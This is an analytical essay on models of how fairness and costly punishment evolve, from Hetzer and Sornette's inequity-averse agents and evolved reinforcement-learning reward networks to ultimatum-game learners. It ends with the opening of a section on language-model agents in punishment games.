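Hughes and colleagues set their agents' envy and guilt by hand and suggested that evolution could do it instead. Hetzer and Sornette had already tried something similar in March 2013. They gave simulated agents different attitudes to unequal outcomes and let them compete over many generations in the token game that the Zurich students had played. The attitude that won every contest was a dislike of earning less than the others despite having contributed at least as much, not a general dislike of unequal payoffs. Agents with the winning attitude came to punish free riders about as heavily as the students did.

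### An agent with three traits

The agents play in groups of four, with the same returns as in Zurich and fines at 3 to 1. An agent has three traits:

- **Its contribution, *m*.** This is the number of tokens it puts into the project.
- **Its propensity to punish, *k*.** The agent spends *k* times the gap in contributions on fining each member that contributed less than it did. It never fines anyone else. With a *k* of 0.25, an agent that contributed 20 spends 2 tokens on fining one that contributed 12, and the target loses 6.
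- **Its preference type.** This determines which outcomes lead the agent to change *m* and *k*.

Each period has five steps:

1. The agents contribute and share the return.
2. They fine the members that contributed less.
3. Any agent whose outcome is of a kind it dislikes adds a random number between −0.005 and 0.005 to its *m*, and another to its *k*. Neither trait can fall below zero.
4. Each agent adds its payoff to its wealth and pays a living cost, which equals the group's average payoff or 0.0001, whichever is greater.
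5. An agent whose wealth has fallen below zero dies. Its replacement gets the survivors' average *m* and *k*, weighted by their wealth, with another small random change.

The agents have no memory of one another and do not plan. They start with no wealth, and at first they contribute nothing and punish nobody. They live for about 160 periods on average, so a run of 10 million periods covers tens of thousands of generations.

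### How much punishment is enough?

Suppose all four members contribute the same amount, and then one withholds a token. It keeps the token but loses its 0.4 share of the return, so it gains 0.6. Each of the other three spends *k* to fine it 3*k*, so it loses 9*k* in total. Withholding therefore pays only if 9*k* is less than 0.6, so a *k* above 1/15 (about 0.067) deters an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

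This is not enough in the simulation, because survival depends on how an agent does relative to its group. Withholding a token also makes each of the others poorer, by the 0.4 they no longer receive and the *k* they spend on the fine. The withholder's position relative to them changes by

(0.6 − 9k) + (0.4 + k) = 1 − 8k

so it gains ground until *k* reaches 1/8. If *k* is 0.1, for example, an agent that withholds a token loses 0.3, but each of the others loses 0.5, and low contributions spread.

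The table applies these values to the familiar case in which three players contribute 20 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing.

| Propensity to punish | Each contributor spends | Defector loses | Each contributor ends with | Defector ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 44 |
| 1/15 | 1.3 | 12 | 22.7 | 32 |
| 1/8 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 45 | 19 | −1 |

At 1/15, the fines remove exactly what the defector gained by defecting, and at 1/8 they make all four payoffs equal. At 1/4, the gap is 20 tokens again, as it was before the fines, but the defector is now behind.

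Hetzer and Sornette tested the effect of *k* by holding it fixed in groups that began with contributions of about 10. Cooperation died out when *k* was below about 0.125 and reached its maximum when *k* was about 0.25. Above about 0.125, agents with a higher *k* spent less on fines overall because they had fewer free riders to punish. These runs show that punishment can preserve cooperation, but not that it can create it, since the agents were already cooperating at the start.

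### Which types came to punish?

In the main experiment, Hetzer and Sornette first gave every agent in a population the same preference type and let *m* and *k* evolve. They ran 800 groups of each type. They use "inequity" to mean payoffs that are out of line with contributions.

| Type | When does it change its traits? | What happened to *k*? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding | It earned less than in the previous period | Stayed low |
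| Averse to inequality | Its payoff differed from the others' average by more than a set tolerance | Stayed low with a wide tolerance, kept rising with a narrow one |
| Averse to disadvantageous inequality | It earned less than the others' average | Rose far above the human level |
| Averse to advantageous inequality | It earned more than the others' average | Rose far above the human level |
| Averse to inequity | Either of the two cases below | Rose far above the human level |
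| Averse to disadvantageous inequity | It contributed at least as much as the others but earned less, or contributed more and earned no more | Settled near 0.25 |
| Averse to advantageous inequity | It contributed no more than the others but earned more, or contributed less and earned no less | Rose far above the human level |

The averse types also change their traits when they earn less than 0.0001. This rule makes them start changing even though nobody earns anything at first and there is no inequality to react to.

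Only the agents averse to disadvantageous inequity eventually stopped changing their traits. When *k* is below 1/8, a free rider ends up ahead of the members that contributed more, so those members keep changing their traits. Above 1/8, agents that contribute less also earn less, so this reason for changing disappears. Deaths were still frequent when *k* was between about 0.125 and 0.2. Agents with a *k* near 0.25 were wealthier and lived longer, so they passed on their traits more often and the population settled near that value.

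The other averse types had no such stable state. Agents that dislike earning less than average, for example, change their traits even when they earn less because others have fined them for free riding. Larger fines leave these free riders further below average, which they dislike more.

Hetzer and Sornette conclude that punishment emerged under all six kinds of aversion. But *k* cannot fall below zero and has no upper limit, so an agent that keeps changing it at random will tend to drift upwards even without selection. With steps of this size, a random walk typically moves 0.25 from its starting point after about 7,500 changes. Some of the punishment in populations whose agents keep changing *k* may be due to drift, although heavy punishers in several of these populations were also wealthier. Drift cannot explain why *k* stopped near 0.25 for one type.

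### Six contests

Hetzer and Sornette next let the preference type itself evolve. Each run began with 128 groups made up entirely of one of the other six types. A newborn usually took its type from the wealthier survivors, and small mutations introduced agents averse to disadvantageous inequity. These agents took over in all six cases.

Selection favoured only one form of inequality aversion, a dislike of being worse off that takes contributions into account. The losing types included all three that compare payoffs without regard to contributions, which are the closest to Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

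Hetzer and Sornette attribute the success of this type to greater wealth, longer lives and smaller fluctuations in behaviour. The fluctuations matter because, in a group that punishes, an agent does best by contributing what the others contribute. If it contributes less, the others fine it, and if it contributes more, it pays for a return that everyone shares. Self-regarding agents change their contributions whenever their payoff falls, so they keep moving away from the group's level, whereas the successful agents keep their contributions steady once they have no cause for dissatisfaction.

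They may therefore have won because they rarely changed their traits, whatever the reason. A useful control would be an agent that changes its traits just as rarely for reasons unrelated to fairness, but none of the seven types fits that description.

### Where does one quarter come from?

In *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, a companion paper published in November 2013, Hetzer and Sornette derived the figure of 0.25 without a simulation. In this version, an agent chooses the contribution that maximizes the sum of the differences between its own payoff and each other agent's. It does not know what the others will contribute, but expects a share *a* of them to contribute more than it does.

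If the agent contributes one more token, it loses 1 relative to the others before any fines. Members that contribute more than it does now fine it less, which improves its relative position by 8*ka*. Its fines on members that contribute less grow, but in a group of four at 3 to 1 these leave its position relative to the others' average unchanged. The agent is content with its contribution when the gain and the loss cancel out:

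8ka = 1, or k = 1/(8a)

Hetzer and Sornette argue that once punishment is strong enough to deter free riding, an agent's best guess is to contribute the median of what it expects from the others. Half of them then contribute more, so *a* is 1/2 and *k* is 1/4. For a group of *n* and an impact ratio of *r* to 1, the general result is

k = 2 / (n(r − 1))

The derivation depends heavily on setting *a* to 1/2. If an agent expected two-thirds of the others to contribute more, the same condition would give 0.19, and if it expected only one-third, 0.375. Inequity aversion doesn't determine the exact figure either, since it only requires *k* to be above 1/(8a), the level below which agents still have something to object to. Hetzer and Sornette take the condition for the best contribution and solve it for the level of punishment, so no agent in the derivation chooses *k* to maximize anything.

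The quantity that the agents maximize is also a strange basis for a theory of fairness. An agent that maximizes the sum of differences dislikes being behind but likes being ahead just as much, so it is competitive rather than egalitarian. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, it has a positive α and a negative β.

The companion paper also argues that a single agent of the winning type can invade a group of three self-regarding agents. The newcomer sometimes contributes a little less than they do and sometimes a little more. Hetzer and Sornette calculate that it gains on the others if its contribution is the smaller one more than about a fifth of the time. They treat the range of probabilities above this threshold as an 82 per cent chance of success, which assumes that every probability is equally likely. The condition is also odd for an argument about fairness, because the newcomer does better the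 more often it contributes less than the self-regarding agents.

### How good is the match with people?

To compare the agents with people, Hetzer and Sornette pooled three experiments from Zurich and Boston, with 440 participants. For each pair of players, they divided the amount the higher contributor spent on fining the lower one by the difference between their contributions. The median was 0.25. In the simulation paper, they tested whether the median for each type of agent differed from this, and found no sign of a difference for the winning type (p = 0.943) but a clear difference for the other six.

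A high p-value does not prove that two medians are equal, because a test can miss a real difference. According to Hetzer and Sornette, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the human median runs from 0.242 to 0.266 in the first Zurich experiment, from 0.249 to 0.334 in the second, and from 0.157 to 0.261 in Boston. These estimates are at least fairly precise, and a simulation that settled at 0.1 or 0.5 would not have matched them. Even with a matching median, the agents punish differently from people. They fine every lower contributor in exact proportion to the gap, while people often do not punish a lower contributor at all. In the first Zurich experiment, each stranger was the higher contributor in at most 15 pairings on average and imposed about five fines. The median of 0.25 therefore probably leaves out the many cases in which nobody punished.

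The model's history is another reason for caution. In their 2009 preprint, Hetzer and Sornette reported a close match at a *k* of about 0.2. They used only the two Zurich experiments, averaged the ratios within each group, and found no significant difference between the whole simulated and observed distributions (p of about 0.2). They also noted that an earlier paper by Darcet and Sornette, *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment*, had derived 0.2 mathematically. By 2013 the simulation had different rules for survival and for changing contributions, the human data included a third experiment, and the derivation was new. The simulated, observed and derived values had all moved from about 0.2 to 0.25.

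Each of these changes may have been an improvement, and Hetzer and Sornette are right that they did not tune a parameter to fit the data. But changing a model's rules can also make it fit better, so agreement with the data after such changes is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

The general formula makes predictions that new experiments could test. All three experiments used groups of four and an impact ratio of about 3 to 1, so they test the formula at only one point. It predicts a *k* of 0.1 for groups of ten at the same ratio. It predicts 0.5 for groups of four at 2 to 1, which would mean that people spend twice as much on punishment when each token does less harm. As the ratio approaches 1 to 1, the predicted spending grows without limit. In the 2005 experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, cooperators still punished at 1 to 1, but their spending stayed within ordinary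 limits.

The model also applies only to populations that rarely punish cooperators, as Hetzer and Sornette acknowledge. Herrmann and colleagues found that people in 16 cities treated free riders similarly, as one would expect if evolution had given people a common *k*. But the cities differed widely in antisocial punishment (punishing cooperators), which the model's agents cannot do.

### When harming others helps

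That restriction matters more because of how the agents' living cost works. Suppose contributor A spends 1 token to fine defector D, who loses 3. The group's total payoff falls by 4, so the average payoff and everyone's living cost each fall by 1.

| | Change in payoff | Change in living cost | Change in wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher A | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Defector D | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Contributor B | 0 | −1 | +1 |
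| Contributor C | 0 | −1 | +1 |

A's wealth is the same as if it had not punished. As long as the average payoff stays above the floor of 0.0001, punishment costs the punisher tokens without reducing its chance of survival. B and C still do better than A, so second-order free riders still have an advantage, but a punisher no longer falls behind the group as a whole.

This result depends on the group size of four and the ratio of 3 to 1. In a group of ten, the same fine would lower the average by only 0.4, and A's wealth would fall by 0.6. Hetzer and Sornette simulated only groups of four, so their results do not show whether the winning type would still punish, or still win, if punishing reduced its wealth.

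If the rules had allowed agents to fine higher contributors, selection would have done little to discourage this antisocial punishment. The punisher would still have lost no wealth, and a competitor for survival would have lost 2. Rand and Nowak had already found that cooperation mostly collapsed in their own model when they removed the same restriction.

Biologists call an act spiteful if it harms both the individual that does it and another. Hetzer and Sornette concede that the agents' fines could count as spite, since punisher and target both end up with less. They prefer to call the fines altruistic because the other members gain in relative terms. A result in the 2009 preprint also hints that relative survival itself promotes punishment. Even the self-regarding agents in Hetzer and Sornette's earlier model punished a little, and they stopped completely when nothing threatened their survival.

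Hetzer and Sornette tried two other survival rules in 2013 and got essentially the same results. In one, the poorest member of each group risked death, and in the other, a whole generation died at a fixed age. Under both rules, however, agents still passed on their traits in proportion to their wealth, so an agent could benefit from making others poorer.

### A trigger for change

It is also debatable whether these agents dislike anything, since their aversion is not a term in a utility function. An agent with a complaint changes *k* at random instead of trying to remove the cause. It is as likely to lower *k* as to raise it, unless *k* is already zero. In the next period it fines lower contributors at the new rate, whether or not it still has a complaint.

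Hughes and colleagues' envious agents can learn that fining whoever is ahead reduces their own penalty. Hetzer and Sornette's agents instead follow something closer to a stopping rule, searching at random until a certain kind of outcome no longer occurs. Selection also favoured the aversion from among seven preferences that the designers had supplied, so the contests show which of the seven does best under these rules, not how such a preference first arises.

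Economists often study the evolution of preferences with stricter models, in which agents maximize their utility but only material payoffs determine which utility functions spread. A preference then survives only if acting on it raises an agent's material payoff, for instance because others expect it and behave differently. The November paper moves some way in this direction, but it deliberately equates utility with evolutionary success, so it cannot show how a preference that departs from material self-interest might survive.

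### Fairness through spite

Other models produce fair behaviour without any dislike of inequality. Many use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder interested only in money would accept any positive amount, but people often reject low offers and commonly propose fair ones.

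Suppose the sum is 1 and the proposer can offer either 0.5 or 0.1. A responder who rejects 0.1 gives up 0.1 and denies the proposer 0.9, so rejection is costly punishment with an impact ratio of 9 to 1. An offer of 0.5 always earns the proposer 0.5, while an offer of 0.1 earns 0.9 only if the responder accepts it. Once more than four-ninths of responders reject low offers, proposers earn more on average by offering half, even if they don't dislike inequality.

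Responders can bring this about without being fair themselves. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, define a spiteful player as one who makes low offers but rejects low offers from others. They cite an earlier model in which fairness evolved through such players, provided that individuals mostly met others unlike themselves. They also list small populations among the conditions that allow spite to persist, and the winners in Hetzer and Sornette's simulation evolved in groups of four.

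Spite does not always lead to fairness. In Patra and colleagues' model, prejudiced players raise their low offers and reduce their high demands when they meet one another, and treat everyone else worse. When these adjustments reach half the difference between the high and low offers, or 0.2 in this example, spiteful players suddenly become dominant. The raised offer and the reduced demand are then both 0.3, so prejudiced spiteful players can accept one another's offers while still rejecting low offers from outsiders.

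Some evidence from people fits spite or rivalry better than a single sense of fairness. *Correlation of positive and negative reciprocity fails to confer an evolutionary advantage* (2013) cites experiments in which people's readiness to reject unfair offers was unrelated to how prosocially they behaved in other games. If both came from one preference for fairness, they should be correlated. In the paper's model of players on a grid, cooperators who both punished defectors and rewarded other cooperators had no advantage over those who did only one.

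Rewarding may still help punishment to get started, even if different individuals reward and punish. *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* studies preferences for reciprocity, not for equal payoffs, and relies on selection between groups. In the model, players who like to reward friendly behaviour can invade a selfish population. Their presence then helps players who like to punish hostile behaviour, who eventually crowd out every other type.

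### Fairness through reputation or partner choice

A responder may also reject a low offer to get better ones later. Berger and De Silva point out that a simple ultimatum game has the same structure as their game about property, in which an owner fights back to deter the next passer-by. A proposer with 10 dollars can split the money evenly or try to keep more than half. If proposers can learn that a responder rejected the last uneven split, they will offer that responder even splits.

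In their model, players who check reputations make it worthwhile to resist while a norm is forming. Fair treatment can then continue after nearly everyone has stopped checking. An observer who saw only this later stage might attribute the fair treatment to a taste for fairness.

The players in Zurich were anonymous, so reputation could explain the fines only through habits that people had formed elsewhere and brought into the laboratory. Hetzer and Sornette make a similar assumption when they treat each student's propensity to punish as a fixed product of genes and culture.

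Partner choice, which Patra and colleagues also list among the mechanisms behind fair offers, gives responders a more immediate reason to refuse. If a responder can turn down 0.1 and look for someone else, refusing gives a higher expected payoff whenever the chance of finding a partner who offers 0.5 is better than one in five. The stingy proposer also loses a partner. Partner choice fits the field evidence that people more often avoid or expel a free rider than take a loss to punish one, but it can't explain why people punish in experiments where nobody can leave.

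In a 2007 experiment by Dawes and colleagues, people paid to reduce high incomes that a computer had assigned at random. The result helps to distinguish between these accounts. Envy and rivalry both predict this behaviour. So, in a sense, does a dislike of disadvantageous inequity, since the poorer players received less even though no one had contributed anything. But Hetzer and Sornette's agents would not have fined anyone in that experiment, whatever their preference type, because they punish only gaps in contributions.

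## Can reinforcement learners acquire a concern for others' rewards?

Hetzer and Sornette let selection choose among seven attitudes they had written. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues left open the harder question of whether reinforcement learners would come to dislike inequality if evolution could shape their rewards. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using Cleanup and Harvest with the same fining beam. Their agents acquired a concern for one another's rewards, but it doesn't look much like inequality aversion, and it helped only when the experimenters arranged the groups or the selection in its favour.

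An acquired preference differs from an acquired policy because it is part of the agent's reward. Further training will undo a policy of sharing apples if the payoffs change so that sharing no longer increases the agent's reward. But if an experimenter wiped the agent's policy and trained a new one, the preference would remain and push the new policy in the same direction. The agents in this experiment keep the two in separate neural networks, which makes it possible to see what evolution changed.

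### A reward term with 14 numbers

Each agent has a policy network, which learns by an actor-critic method, and a much smaller reward network. At every step, the reward network receives one number for each of the five players and turns them into an intrinsic reward:

u = v₁ · max(w₁ · f + b₁, 0) + v₂ · max(w₂ · f + b₂, 0)

Here f is the list of five numbers, with the agent's own number always first. Each of the two units takes a weighted sum of the list, adds a constant *b*, and replaces a negative result with zero. v₁ and v₂ set how much each unit's output counts and whether it is a reward or a penalty. The network has 14 adjustable numbers: ten weights, two constants and two values of *v*.

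Wang and colleagues tried two versions of f. In the retrospective version, each player's number is its recent reward. The weight of a past reward falls by 2.5 per cent per step, so an apple counts half as much after about 27 steps. In the prospective version, the number is the critic's estimate of the player's future reward.

Ordinary learning changes only the policy network. The reward network's 14 numbers change more slowly, by evolution. The program copies fitter networks over less fit ones and occasionally shifts a number in a copy by 0.1. Fitness is a running average of the apples collected minus the losses from fines. It excludes intrinsic rewards, so large intrinsic rewards don't by themselves make a network fitter.

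### Who plays with whom

The program keeps a population of 50 policies, draws five at a time to play, and runs 500 games at once. The table compares the main versions of the experiment, using recent rewards.

| Reward network | How the program forms groups | Group's reward in Cleanup | Group's reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Like with like | No better | No better |
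| One per agent | At random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Like with like | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five players | At random | Very high | Very high |

Five agents in Harvest collect a total of 400 if they all eat as fast as they can. The shared networks did about as well as the inequality aversion that Hughes and colleagues set by hand.

The program ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and groups those of similar rank. In Cleanup, it measures cooperation by the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in its last episode, and in Harvest by how far the agent's reward fell below the group's average. The Harvest measure is crude because an agent that stripped a patch and then lost 50 points to the beam would rank as very cooperative.

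The token game shows why individual networks fail in random groups. If an agent's reward network leads it to contribute and it meets three defectors, it earns 8 while they earn 28, so the program copies the defectors' networks. If contributors meet only contributors, they earn 32 each while the defectors earn 20 among themselves, and selection favours the contributors' networks. Matching does not help agents without a reward network, presumably because they all learn to defect and leave no cooperators to group together.

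### The experimenters supplied the group selection

Shared reward networks achieved the same result without any ranking by cooperativeness. In each episode, the program gives all five players the same reward network but different policies. It then selects policies by their own rewards and reward networks by the total reward of the groups that used them. In the token game, a network that makes everyone contribute would score 128, and one that makes everyone defect would score 80.

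Sharing one reward network among all five players may matter more than scoring it on the group's total reward. When the players share a network, their average reward is a fifth of the total, so selection on either measure would rank the networks in the same order. Sharing also prevents an agent with a selfish reward network from being grouped with four generous ones and exploiting them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately structured the selection, because evolutionary theory predicts that altruism won't evolve among individuals who meet at random and compete on their own success. They compare a shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread through the success of the groups that hold it, whatever happens to particular members. But real groups rarely consist entirely of people with identical preferences. The experiment shows what selection between groups can produce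 in reinforcement learners, but not how such selection would arise without an experimenter.

### Fewer fines and more equality

In Harvest, agents with shared networks based on recent rewards ate their apples much later in the episode than agents without reward networks, and divided them very equally. They also fined one another less than agents with individual networks or with networks based on expected rewards. The envious agents of Hughes and colleagues had protected the apples by fining, but lost much of the gain in doing so.

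Networks are selected on the group's total, which helps to explain the difference. Each hit removes 51 points from the group, so a network that encourages firing raises that total only if each hit saves more than 51 apples, about an eighth of what a selfish group collects in an episode.

Fines were much rarer in Cleanup. Equality fluctuated during training there and tended to be lower than in Harvest, even in groups with high rewards. This is unsurprising, because the fitness measure did not include equality, and a group can produce plenty of apples while some members clean and others eat. The equality in Harvest was not selected for either.

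Every version of the experiment included the fining beam, so the results can't show whether the power to punish helped concern for others to evolve. The most successful groups issued few fines, which suggests that they did not depend on much punishment by the end, though fines may have mattered earlier.

### Is the evolved reward a dislike of inequality?

The reward network could have represented something close to Fehr and Schmidt's formula. One unit could give the agent's own reward a weight of −1 and each of the other four rewards a weight of 1/4, so that it responds only when the agent earns less than the others' average. The other unit could have the opposite weights, so that it responds only when the agent earns more. If v₁ and v₂ were both negative, the agent would lose reward in both cases.

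Wang and colleagues found that the evolved weights on the players' rewards tended to be arbitrary but positive. In Cleanup, one of the two values of *v* had also shrunk to nearly zero, leaving a single unit that adds up everyone's rewards. They interpret this to mean that agents simply found it rewarding when others were rewarded, which is a form of altruism rather than inequality aversion. Suppose an agent's recent rewards come to 5 and another's rise from 5 to 10. An inequality-averse agent would lose utility because it is now behind, but an agent with this network would gain.

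In Harvest, v₁ and v₂ were both large and had opposite signs, and the constants showed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents needed a more complex reward to keep one another from overharvesting. A made-up example shows how this could work. If S is the sum of everyone's recent rewards, the network might compute

u = max(S + 10, 0) − 2 · max(S − 10, 0)

This rises until S reaches 10 and then falls, so it is highest for a group that eats at a moderate rate. It does not depend on how the apples are divided, because S is 10 whether one agent has eaten ten apples or all five have eaten two each.

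Two units with opposite signs could also compare the agent's reward with the others' rewards, if one unit gave more weight to the agent's reward and the other gave more weight to theirs. But Wang and colleagues report no such specialization. They attribute this to random grouping, which put a different agent in a given place in the list each time. That explains the weights on the other four players' rewards but not the weight on the agent's own reward, which always came first.

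These agents acquired a preference in the strict sense, since selection changed their reward and not only their policies. The preference was a concern for others' rewards in Cleanup and probably closer to a concern for restraint in Harvest. A more direct test for inequality aversion would hold an agent's own reward fixed, vary another's, and check whether the intrinsic reward is highest when the two are equal.

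### Fair learners against selfish ones

The individual reward networks failed because a cooperator in a mixed group earns less than the defectors around it. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, found that when agents interact in pairs, a concern for fairness can succeed on individual payoffs alone because it changes what the partner learns.

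In the main example, two players play many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A selfish learner repeatedly tries a small random change to its strategy and keeps the change if its own payoff rises. A fair learner mostly keeps changes that narrow the gap between the players' payoffs when that gap is large, and changes that raise their total payoff when it is small.

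About 6 per cent of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, while the great majority ended in constant defection. When a fair learner was paired with a selfish one, most pairs ended up cooperating.

If both players start by defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. Because it also cares about the gap between their payoffs, it doesn't cooperate unconditionally with a partner that defects. Suppose it learns to cooperate with probability *p* after its partner cooperates and *q* after its partner defects. The partner then gives up 1 point by cooperating and gains 2(p − q) in the next round. Once *p* exceeds *q* by more than one-half, even a selfish partner earns more by cooperating, and it learns to do so.

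The game has no fines, but withholding cooperation can serve as punishment. It leaves the partner with 2 fewer points and the punisher with 1 more, so the fair learner avoids the immediate loss that led most self-interested agents to give up fining. The learner also can't punish the wrong player, because it has only one partner. McAvoy and colleagues point out that in larger groups, a player who withholds cooperation punishes everyone, and each player has less influence on the others. Their result therefore may not carry over to games like Cleanup.

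The two ways of learning then competed, and the more successful one spread through the population. When selection acted on payoffs after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won, because fair learners had lost points before their partners changed. When selection acted after about 60 learning steps, fair learning took over even if only one learner in a thousand had started with it. Between about 20 and 60 steps, whichever way of learning was common enough at the start won.

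Fairness helped only when learners also aimed for a high total payoff. Learners that aimed only to reduce the gap between payoffs ended up with equal but low payoffs, and learners that aimed only for a high total were easy for selfish partners to exploit. Learners that combined fairness with their own payoff did about as badly as two selfish learners. This last type is closest to Fehr and Schmidt's formula, although it switches between its two aims rather than adding them together.

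Selection also did not favour equality for its own sake. In the hero game, two players do best by choosing different actions, but one then earns more than the other. Selfish pairs often settled into a pattern in which the same player always earned more. A pair with a fair learner took turns, which made the payoffs equal without raising their average, so fair learning could not displace selfish learning. The same can happen in some versions of the snowdrift game, where selfish pairs already tend to reach the highest total.

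Unlike the evolved reward networks, the preference in this study was predefined. Learning changed the players' policies, and selection changed how common the preference was. In the prisoner's dilemma, fair learners mainly raised payoffs, since most selfish pairs both defected and so already earned equal payoffs. In the hero game, fair learners made payoffs more equal but no higher.

McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program that was either generous or extortionate. Always cooperating would earn a person the most against either program. This also led to the fairest outcome against the generous program, but it left the person much further behind the extortionate one. People cooperated in about 31 per cent of the first three rounds. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85 per cent of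 the time against the generous program and 33 per cent of the time against the extortionate one.

These people seem to have given up money to avoid being exploited, which fits both a dislike of having less and a wish to retaliate. The difference disappeared when people knew in advance that they were playing a computer. That doesn't favour either explanation, since a program has no earnings to envy and people are unlikely to resent it.

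### Learning to refuse low offers

Agents can also learn to treat one another more fairly without any social term in their reward. In *Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2016), groups of *N* agents divide a sum of 1. A proposer offers a share *p*, which the other *N* − 1 agents split equally if the proposal passes. Each responder accepts if *p* is at least its threshold, *q*. If fewer than *M* responders accept, nobody gets anything. A refusal that blocks an offer is therefore a form of costly punishment, as in the two-player ultimatum game.

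The agents learned only from their own payoffs. Each kept a score for every combination of offer and threshold, added its payoff to the score of the combination it had just used, and chose each combination with probability proportional to its score.

Rational players would always accept, whatever the group's size or voting rule, and proposers would keep nearly everything. The learning agents' average threshold instead rose towards 0.5 in larger groups. As groups grew, proposers offered less if a single acceptance was enough, because someone was likely to accept, and more if everyone had to accept.

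Santos and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the higher thresholds than a growing insistence on fairness. A single responder who blocks an offer of 0.1 loses 0.1, while each of ten responders loses only 0.01, so agents in large groups have much less reason to learn to accept. A payoff of zero leaves a score unchanged, so refusing doesn't lower it. Thresholds chosen at random between 0 and 1 would also average 0.5. A high threshold can result from weak pressure to lower it, like the upward drift of punishment in some of Hetzer and Sornette's populations.

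These agents learned policies but acquired no new preferences. Even the more generous offers did not necessarily equalize payoffs. With ten responders, an offer of 0.5 leaves the proposer with 0.5 and each responder with 0.05. Equal shares would require an offer of 10/11, or about 0.91.

A later study, *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019), found that adding agents programmed to be pro-social made fair behaviour more stable, even under lenient voting rules, though part of that fairness came from the programmers.

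Learning parameters alone can determine whether agents play fairly. In *Decoding fairness* (2024), pairs of Q-learners in the ultimatum game settled on fair offers when they gave great weight to future rewards and revised their estimates slowly. Agents that revised their estimates quickly or gave future rewards little weight settled on low offers. Suppose refusing an offer of 0.3 once is enough to get 0.5 in every later round. The refusal loses 0.3 now and gains 0.2 in each later round. With a discount factor of γ, those gains are worth 0.2γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the loss when γ is above 0.6. An agent that refuses for this reason does so for its own later reward, and would stop refusing if proposers stopped responding.

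How agents learn also seems to matter. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study of players on a grid in which Q-learners reached a higher level of fairness than players who imitated successful neighbours.

Shares can become equal even when refusals contribute little. Takesue, Ozawa and Morikawa (2016), in *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game*, simulated proposers who could make different offers to two responders and needed only one to accept. Players copied one another's strategies and sometimes dropped the partners from their worst game. When players rarely changed partners, proposers favoured the responder who resembled them in an arbitrary trait and neglected the other. Frequent changes led proposers to treat both responders well, because stingy proposers lost partners.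 The responders' minimum acceptable offers then made almost no difference as long as they stayed below the actual offers.

### Recent work on punishment and learned preferences

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to let agents punish one another while learning or evolution shapes their concern for others' rewards. Recent methods for punishing agents each omit part of this combination. In the work of Tang and colleagues, agents learn to recognize defection, but a formula determines when they punish, and their rewards don't depend on how others are doing. Wei and colleagues rewarded agents for altruism and fairness, but chose the form and weights of those preferences themselves.

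*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) takes up kin selection, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as a next step. Each agent's reward includes the rewards of others, weighted by how similar their artificial genes are. If two agents share three genes out of four, each gives the other's reward a weight of 0.75. If cooperating takes 1 point from an agent and gives its partner 2, the cooperator's reward rises by 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 0.5, so it does better to cooperate than to defect. But the designers' formula determines how much each agent cares about the others.

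Mohamed and colleagues ran the closest recent test with a fining beam. Their agents learn to estimate others' rewards but not how much to care about them. The researchers chose the weights agents give to others' rewards by training many candidates and keeping the best. This resembles selection by hand, and its results depend on how "best" is defined. They used two criteria, the group's total reward and Nash welfare, which is roughly the geometric mean of the agents' rewards and falls sharply when any agent gets very little.

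In Cleanup, the altruistic agents had the highest total reward but a Nash welfare of 70, compared with 270 for the inequality-averse agents that estimated one another's rewards and looked ahead. Selection on the group's total reward, as in the 2019 experiment, would therefore tend to favour altruism in this game. Selection on Nash welfare might produce inequality aversion in Cleanup, but it wouldn't reliably do so in other games, because in Harvest the agents whose rewards took no account of the others had the highest Nash welfare.

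## Do language-model agents punish free riders, and do they mind inequality?

Reinforcement learners start a game with no notion of fairness, so anything resembling one has to come from their rewards. A language model is a neural network trained to continue human text and then to follow instructions. Its training text includes a lot about fairness and free riding, and probably many accounts of the public goods game itself. An agent built on one may therefore punish a defector in its first round, before it has any experience of whether punishing benefits it.

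### How do these agents learn?

In most of the experiments, the model's parameters never change. A program prompts the model with a description of the game and adds the results of each decision to the next prompt. Whatever an agent learns from a fine exists only in that text, and is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. When a Q-learner loses 4 tokens by fining someone, its update automatically makes fining less likely. A language model has to infer from the record that the fine left it worse off, and it may fail to.

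Agents can also learn by copying, as in the evolutionary models. After a round, the program compares two agents' payoffs and sometimes gives one agent the other's strategy by changing the instructions in its prompt.

Retraining would be closer to reinforcement learning, but it is rare in this work. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, adjusted one model's parameters until its choices between investments matched a level of risk aversion they chose. None of the punishment experiments below retrained its agents.

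### A choice between two groups

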